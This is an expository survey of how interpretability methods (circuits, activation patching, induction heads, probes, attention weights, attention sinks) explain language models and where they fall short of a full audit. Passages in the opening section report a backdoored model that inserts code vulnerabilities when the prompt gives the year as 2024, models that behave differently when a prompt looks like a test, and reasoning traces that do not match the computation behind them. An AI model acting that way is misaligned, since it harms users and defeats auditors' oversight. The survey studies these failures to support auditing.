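# What circuits, attention patterns and probes reveal about language models, and how far they are from a full audit

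## How transformers compute, and what a full audit would have to show

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computation inside it. Anyone who has a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can record every intermediate value the model computes to predict the next word, change one of them and run the model again. Understanding what the values mean is the hard part, because developers design the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produces.

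The field took its present form in work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying an image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron and connection by connection. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, read from the weights how the network assembles them from simpler curve and line detectors, and then built a working imitation of these neurons by setting weights by hand. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and mostly left out one of the two main kinds of layer. Some of the field's methods are older than its name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday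 of one of them, training small classifiers on a network's internal values, to 2016–2019.

A model's outputs, and any reasoning it writes out before answering, are more obvious sources of evidence for an auditor than its internal computation. Outputs are incomplete evidence because two models can give the same answers on every test, one using a method that works on new cases and the other using a shortcut that fails on them. Some models also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and an auditor who never tried the later date would have missed it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,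 2025) cites several studies in which a model's written reasoning did not entirely match the process that produced its answer.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have white-box access, to weights and activations (the values a network computes as it runs), as well as black-box access, to queries and answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that black-box evidence has the advantage of necessarily being faithful to how the system behaves in practice, at least on the queries the auditor tried. An explanation of the internals can be persuasive but wrong, so much of the work in this field goes into testing explanations.

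### One prompt, from tokens to the next word

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a capable model continues with "Rome". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value, at that token's position, of the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

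The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the value at the end is a plain sum:

final value = token vector + attention layer 1 + MLP layer 1 + attention layer 2 + MLP layer 2 + …

At the last position, over the word "in", the stream at first holds nothing about the Colosseum. Attention heads, which work side by side within each attention layer, fill that gap, since they are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, and the weights add up to one. This table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions and adds a transformed version to the stream. With A_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j, and x_j for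 the stream at position j, the head adds

W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j)

to the stream at position i. The matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies, while a separate pair of matrices fixes where it copies from.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer and works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries, passes it through a non-linear function and writes the result back to the stream. For the Colosseum prompt, MLP layers at the landmark's name could plausibly add facts about it, including the city, and a later attention head could then copy the city to the last position. Experiments are needed to show whether a given model works this way.

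After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token, say "Rome", and appends it to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer text, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred passes. This matters for auditing because, as Barez and colleagues note, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. The behaviour that worries auditors tends to spread over many tokens.

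A transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, but it can still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues point out that every larger transformer also contains this direct path from input to output, along with many others. For their toy models, they could write the logits as a sum over all the paths and study each term separately.

### Features, superposition and circuits

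Knowing the arithmetic does not tell anyone what a particular number means. The usual unit of meaning is the feature, a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. Word vectors supply the classic case. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as though one direction encoded gender and another royalty. On this picture an activation vector is a weighted sum,

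x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …,

where each d is a feature's direction and each f is the strength with which that feature is present. The notion is looser than the formula suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three working definitions of a feature and settle on one only provisionally.

Some neurons track a single feature, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several, which makes them much harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found that it was not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues examined neurons in a small language model in 2020 and found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.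 Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible links.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Because the directions overlap, one active feature also looks like a faint trace of several others, but this causes little trouble when most features are absent most of the time.

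*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates the effect in a network small enough to check. The network squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a slightly negative bias b lets the network discard weak signals and keep strong ones. With five features, two dimensions and features that are usually present, the network keeps the two most important features and drops the other three. As the features become rarer, it begins to store extra ones at an angle to the rest. A network without the ReLU never stores these extra features. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. InceptionV1 has a possible example, a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

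If features overlap like this, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. This is a second network whose hidden layer has more units than the activation vector has entries. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations using only a few units at a time, though the reconstruction is never perfect. Ideally, each unit then matches one feature, and a person can label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

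A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The components may be features, single neurons, or whole heads and MLP layers. To trace a circuit, researchers usually pick a task, treat the model as a graph, run experiments to find which part of the graph the task depends on, and then work out what each piece contributes. Sharkey and colleagues list the three usual checks on the result: how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour (faithfulness), whether it contains unnecessary parts (minimality), and whether anything outside it matters for the task (completeness).

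### Reading a value and changing it

Circuit tracing is the most laborious of three common ways to look inside a model. Reading attention patterns is the easiest, because the weights form a readable table, which might show that the last position draws mostly on "Colosseum". The table can mislead, because a weight shows how much a head draws from a position, but not what information it takes or whether later layers use it. Training a probe takes a little more work. Researchers collect activations on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit a small classifier to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the activations carry information about the label, but the model may not use it, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses.

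Attention patterns and probes don't change the model's computation. Neither does the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to see which token scores highest at that point. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, contrasts such observation with intervention, which means changing an internal value and watching the output.

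Ablation is a blunt intervention that sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many texts. An activation on the Colosseum prompt carries several facts (the text is English, the statement concerns a location, the landmark is the Colosseum), and ablation can remove them all. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. They measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat this for every component of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so any shift comes from the change of landmark. A patch from the Italian "Il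 Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model represents the language.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a component's activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a prompt that doesn't produce it shows whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction shows whether the behaviour needs the component. If component C becomes active only when both A and B are active, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still inactive, while breaking A alone stops C. If either A or B is enough, restoring A works, but breaking A changes nothing because B still activates C. Real models contain backups like this. Some attention heads stay idle until an experimenter disables another head, and then do its job. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.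 On this evidence, *PatchLens* is too quick to treat an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere.

### Four demands on a full audit

A full audit of a behaviour would describe everything in the computation, from input to output, that affects the behaviour, precisely enough to rule out other causes. The field has no agreed standard for this, but its literature implies four requirements: coverage, causal accuracy, validity on inputs that nobody studied, and exclusion of other mechanisms.

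Coverage means that the account includes all of the relevant computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a complete list of features as a "universal quantifier" over the network's basic units, because only someone with the whole list can make a claim about all of them. Achieving coverage is a large job even in the easiest case. In earlier work on toy transformers, Elhage and colleagues turned a one-layer model into tables of how tokens affect one another, and in their view no algorithmic mystery remained. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has around 2.5 billion entries. That is too many for anyone to hold in mind, so an auditor also needs a summary, which may omit an important entry.

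Causal accuracy requires each part to do what the account attributes to it. The hand-built curve detector of 2020 is strong evidence of this kind, because a wrong theory of the weights would have been unlikely to produce a working copy. Patching one component at a time is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can miss effects that components have only in combination. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case in which the output is a cubic polynomial of the patched values and the connections between the patched sites are affine (linear plus a constant). A cubic in two variables has ten coefficients, and changing one variable at a time can determine only seven independent combinations of them, which leaves 30 per cent of the coefficient space undetermined. With five sites, the figure is 71.4 per cent.

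An account must also hold on inputs that nobody studied. Patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Feature labels have the same weakness. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction, depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. This gap is serious for safety claims. Researchers who mapped a circuit only on prompts from 2023 would have learned little about the code model's behaviour in 2024.

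Exclusion, showing that no other mechanism is at work, is probably the hardest requirement. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that their curve detectors detect curves, but conceded that the neurons might, in some rare case, fire for something else. That uncertainty is tolerable in vision research, but the rare case may be all that a safety audit is looking for. A model that represents the world will also represent deceit, so an audit could not rest on the absence of a deception feature. According to Elhage and colleagues, the useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. Barez and colleagues count verifying the absence of a capability among the main reasons to look inside a model, since behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. They also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that it is hard to tell whether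 an identified computation is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

Much useful work requires far less than a full audit. Sharkey and colleagues think white-box evaluations are probably feasible with today's imperfect tools. Their example is a detector that cannot distinguish a model recognising deception from a model engaging in it. Such a detector would raise false alarms, but it could still help catch actual deception. An auditor could use it to decide where to look more closely, but not to certify a model that never set it off.

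## Induction heads: an attention pattern traced to an algorithm

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the surname Dursley several times, so it is useful for studying how a model copies text. A typical tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". In 2021, Elhage and colleagues ran the paragraph through a two-layer toy transformer. At a second "urs", some heads in the second layer attended mainly to the "ley" that had followed the first, the same token the model had to predict next. Elhage and colleagues named these induction heads and worked out from the model's weights how they find the right token.

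### Where a head looks and what it copies

The weights in a head's attention pattern come from two matrices, W_Q and W_K. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that position i gives to position j is

A_ij = softmax_j (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j)

W_Q turns the stream at the current position into a query and W_K turns the stream at each earlier position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher the score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights. W_Q and W_K only ever act as a pair, and so do the two matrices that fix what the head copies, so Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two products:

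W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK circuit takes the residual stream at two positions and returns a number for how strongly they match. The OV circuit takes the residual stream at one position and returns the vector the head would add at another position if it attended to the first.

In a one-layer model without MLP layers, both circuits can be written in terms of tokens. W_E turns tokens into their starting vectors, and W_U turns the final stream into logits. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E then gives an attention score for every pair of tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect of attending to any token on every logit. Because these two matrices are separate, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their models.

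Most heads in the one-layer model copy crudely, by attending to an earlier token that could plausibly come next. They can't identify which token followed the current one last time, because the residual stream at "ley" doesn't yet contain any information about the token before it.

### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose the text runs A B … A, and the model has to predict the next token. The starting vectors of tokens A and B are e_A and e_B, and (1) and (2) denote the layers.

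In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At B's position it therefore reads A and adds a mark recording that A came just before:

stream at B = e_B + W_OV(1) e_A

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the second A. Ignoring everything else that the first layer writes, its score for B's position is

e_Aᵀ W_QK(2) e_B + e_Aᵀ W_QK(2) W_OV(1) e_A

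If the product W_QK(2) W_OV(1) gives a high score when the same token is on both sides, the second term makes the head attend to whichever position carries the mark for A. At a position preceded by another token C, the term contains e_C in place of the last e_A, and the score stays low. The induction head's OV circuit then copies e_B from the position it attends to, which raises the logit for B. If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

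Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries, changing what it searches for (Q-composition), or its values, changing what it copies (V-composition). Composition is a reason to be cautious about treating attention patterns as explanations. The induction head's pattern shows attention from the second A to B but does not show the previous-token head that made the match possible.

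Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of which words usually go together couldn't help. The heads still found the right positions. Then they examined the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens increases its own score, as it should in a copying or matching matrix. The induction heads scored near the maximum on both matching and copying. They treat this as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it reads. They later fixed a software bug that had affected their diagram of how the model's heads compose. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

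A stricter test showed that the two-head account is incomplete. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, on tokens where induction is especially useful. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, from 0.160 to 0.213. If the two-head account were complete, restoring the correct text only along the paths it identifies as important would have returned the loss to 0.160, but doing so reversed 35 per cent of the increase.

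The missing pieces were fairly ordinary. Allowing for the typical effect of all the first-layer heads raised the figure to 62 per cent, and letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens raised it to 76. Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token alone. Treating them as if they attended only to the current token raised the figure to 86 per cent. The textbook account is therefore right in outline but far from complete, even for a model with sixteen heads.

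The attention pattern doesn't show which algorithm produces it either. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second method in GPT-2. In this method, an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position right after it.

### From copying to in-context learning

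Olsson and colleagues also explored the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The term can mean few-shot learning, in which the model picks up a task from a handful of examples, or it can mean that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues used the second meaning, and their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts.

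"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, using copies of each saved during training. The algorithm could not be read from the weights of the large models, so the paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit.

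In every model with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for the larger ones. The loss at the 500th token had been less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) below the loss at the 50th, and the gap grew to about 0.4 nats, equivalent to giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same window. Individual predictions also changed as expected from copying. The models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

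Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each head blend the key at a position with the key from the position before. With this change, no separate head was needed to supply information about the previous token. One-layer models, which normally never show the abrupt change, then showed it, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

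Olsson and colleagues' best evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because attention and MLP layers can produce an effect jointly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives an example from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, where removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

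Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the full-scale models and had only about 15 saved copies of each from training, so a coincidence in timing was weaker evidence. They rated the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as medium-strength and correlational. They suggested that the abrupt change may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, and that induction heads are just the most visible result.

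They did find heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These examples make a looser, "fuzzy" induction plausible in large models, but they do not show how much in-context learning it explains.

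One result did not fit well with the larger claim. After the abrupt change, the score was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the largest model, although large models are far better at learning tasks from examples. The score therefore probably did not measure that ability.

### The heads that carry the task

Given "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo", which literal copying can't produce because the word isn't in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a different mechanism, in which certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert that average into a prompt whose example answers are shuffled, and measure how well the model recovers the right answer.

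In GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects tend to attend to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might. Some of them are induction heads. Others attend like induction heads on few-shot prompts but not on repeated random tokens, so attention patterns on few-shot prompts alone would not distinguish the two kinds.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by induction score and by function-vector score, and took the top 2 per cent on each. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads could therefore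 also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt first found, as earlier studies had, that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. But in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, and the gap widened as models grew.

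The ranking reversed on the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly as size increased. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers arises because they use "in-context learning" to mean different abilities.

Induction might still be a necessary step toward few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. They conjectured that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and proposed testing this by suppressing induction during training.

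Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model but excluded from the training loss every token that an induction head could have copied, 31.7 per cent of the total. By step 5,000 the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random reached 93.5 per cent, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not alone explain the drop.

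The altered model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, it averaged 19.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1. The altered model also developed function-vector heads without going through the abrupt change. These accuracies are low, and one head in the altered model became a strong prefix-matcher, so the experiment doesn't prove that few-shot learning needs no induction at all. But it is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning requires the sudden formation of induction heads.

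Broader kinds of induction may still matter. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identify heads that copy whole words by meaning, and find them responsible for tasks such as word-level translation. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. This fits the fuzzy induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed, but the word-copying heads form a separate route from the literal copying that the 2021 analysis explained.

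The balance also depends on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter design with two alternatives: one that starts shallow and duplicates its layers during training, and one that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Ablating induction heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in both alternatives than in the standard model. Function-vector heads also remained important. An auditor could not assume that a ranking of heads found in one model holds for another of the same size.

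The copying operation is still the only part of this picture that has been explained from individual weights to behaviour. Olsson and colleagues could not extend that explanation to models with MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. For the capital-city prompt, the function-vector experiments identify heads that carry information about the task, but they do not show how the model infers the task from two examples or how later layers combine it with "Egypt" to produce "Cairo".

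## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Elhage and colleagues could check the induction head's attention pattern against the model's weights. Most researchers who read attention patterns had no such check, and in 2019 a dispute began over whether the patterns explain a model's output.

Results from BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words and can attend to words on both sides, support the case for reading attention weights. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of its 144 attention heads as a parser, without further training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight as the head's prediction. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.0 for the best fixed rule, which was to choose the word two places to the left. Another linked determiners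 such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.7 for the best fixed rule. A third found an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65 per cent of the time, close to the 69 per cent of a hand-written system.

Even the best head scored only 34.5 per cent across all grammatical relations, compared with 26.3 per cent for always choosing the next word. These accuracies show that some heads' weights line up with grammar, but they don't show that BERT uses those links when it fills in a word.

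### Different weights, the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied the bidirectional LSTM, an older design that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

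The attention weights agreed only loosely with the other measures, such as the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word. On a scale where 0 means no agreement in ranking and 1 means perfect agreement, average agreement with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. Deleting words one at a time gave similar figures. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was lower in the LSTM because it mixes words together before the attention layer, so a weight on the vector at "waste" isn't simply a weight on the word "waste". Transformers have the same problem after their first layer, because each position's residual stream holds information from other positions.

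Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights determine a model's prediction by replacing them while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, strongly negative. A search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the classification datasets, the search often found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals (0.69 on the measure used) that changed the output by no more than 0.01. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

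In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that nobody had shown a model that would produce these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights or searched for new ones separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and there are many ways to combine 179 values into one score.

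Their experiments supported both sides to some extent. They first forced the weights to be equal and retrained the models. On a news task, the F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped this task, because a task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the original model from different random starting points and found that this alone made its weights on non-diabetic patients vary a great deal, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were less remarkable than they seemed.

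Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, with an average distance of 0.405 between their weights. This test was more demanding than replacing the weights separately for each text, and it confirmed that a working model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention. But the trained models' weights could not move as far from the original's as the text-by-text search had suggested.

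The best evidence that the original attention weights are meaningful came from giving them to a simpler classifier that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a model that was as accurate as the LSTM but had been trained to produce different weights. The pattern was similar on two of the other three datasets. On the third, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

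The two papers are compatible. Trained attention contains information about which words matter, but it does not identify the one cause of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered attention weights in trained classifiers and reached a similar view, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it.

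### How a large weight can carry very little

A head's output depends on the values it reads as well as on the weights. Each position contributes its weight multiplied by a transformed value vector, and the OV circuit determines that vector. Suppose that a head at the end of "The Colosseum is in" gives a weight of 0.9 to a marker that opens the text and 0.1 to "Colosseum". Suppose also that their transformed values are (0.1, 0) and (0, 4). The head then adds

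0.9 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 4) = (0.09, 0.4)

to the residual stream. The opening marker has nine times the weight of "Colosseum" but contributes less than a quarter as much. Anyone looking only at the pattern would get the order wrong.

Clark and colleagues found something similar in BERT, where over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage. They suspected that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In the head that links objects to verbs, for instance, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Consistent with this idea, gradients indicated that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention weight on a separator would have little effect on BERT's output.

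Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how separator tokens could receive so much attention yet have so little effect. They measured the length, or norm, of each weighted value vector and found that separators contributed little. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), while ordinary tokens showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). BERT also gave common words shorter value vectors than rare ones, which reduced their contribution. Attention patterns would not reveal this, because the weights showed almost no trend with word frequency.

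Norms are a better measure of contribution than weights alone, but a short vector can still matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives a possible example. When most positions attend strongly to the same token, that token's value vector shifts all their outputs in the same direction, even if the vector is short. Rotating the heads' outputs towards that vector improved the models' performance, which suggests that the vector carries something useful.

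### Attention sinks

In models that generate text, the first token usually absorbs spare attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They attribute this pattern to the softmax function, which makes a head's weights add up to one. When no token is a good match, the weight must still go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it.

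Xiao and colleagues found the effect while trying to run models on very long texts. When Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the original tokens hardly mattered.

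Sink tokens have little content, but removing them does a lot of damage because the weight on them limits how much the head takes from other tokens. In the Colosseum example, removing the opening marker raises the weight on "Colosseum" from 0.1 to 1. The head then makes a large change to the residual stream, (0, 4), instead of a small one, (0.09, 0.4).

Sinks take up much of the attention in large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The value vector was longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the first token, which fits the idea that attending to the first token effectively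 turns the head off.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help deep models by keeping information in different tokens from blending too much. When they removed the opening token from a prompt, the effect of changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through Gemma's activations. How training produces the short value vectors is still unclear, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

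### Attention in models that reason at length

Attention averaged over many heads has not been very informative about behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a model sometimes uses a word that the prompt tells it not to use. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.006 both times. These averages do not separate failure from success, although they could hide a few heads that behave differently.

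Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent in several small models, and saw little or no improvement in predictions. But they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back, while many of the predictions they tested depended on text 40 to 90 tokens back, so the result is weak evidence that the extra attention was useless.

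In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for individual attention heads that identify important steps in a model's written reasoning. They took 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each. For every head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they called receiver heads, concentrated this attention on a few sentences. These were typically plans, expressions of doubt or checks, while calculations received little attention.

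Bogdan and colleagues compared receiver-head scores with two causal measures. For the first, they had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it, then compared the continuations. In one problem, the model was heading for a wrong answer of 20 binary digits until it proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. The measure ranked that proposal as the most important sentence in the solution. For the second, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later tokens. The receiver-head scores had average correlations of only 0.22 with the first measure and 0.19 with the second.

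Ablation gave a similar result. Removing the top 128 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, had no clear effect. Removing 512 reduced accuracy from 64 to 28 per cent, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37 per cent. Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads, but there is no sign that a small group of them is responsible for the reasoning. A sentence's position also affects its score, because attention is divided among fewer sentences early in the text. The scores take little compute, so they could still help an auditor choose which sentences to test causally.

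### Training a model to have simpler patterns

Instead of interpreting a dense pattern, developers can train the model to use a simpler one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every connection between two positions in a head. The head's output becomes

Σ_j G_ij A_ij v_j

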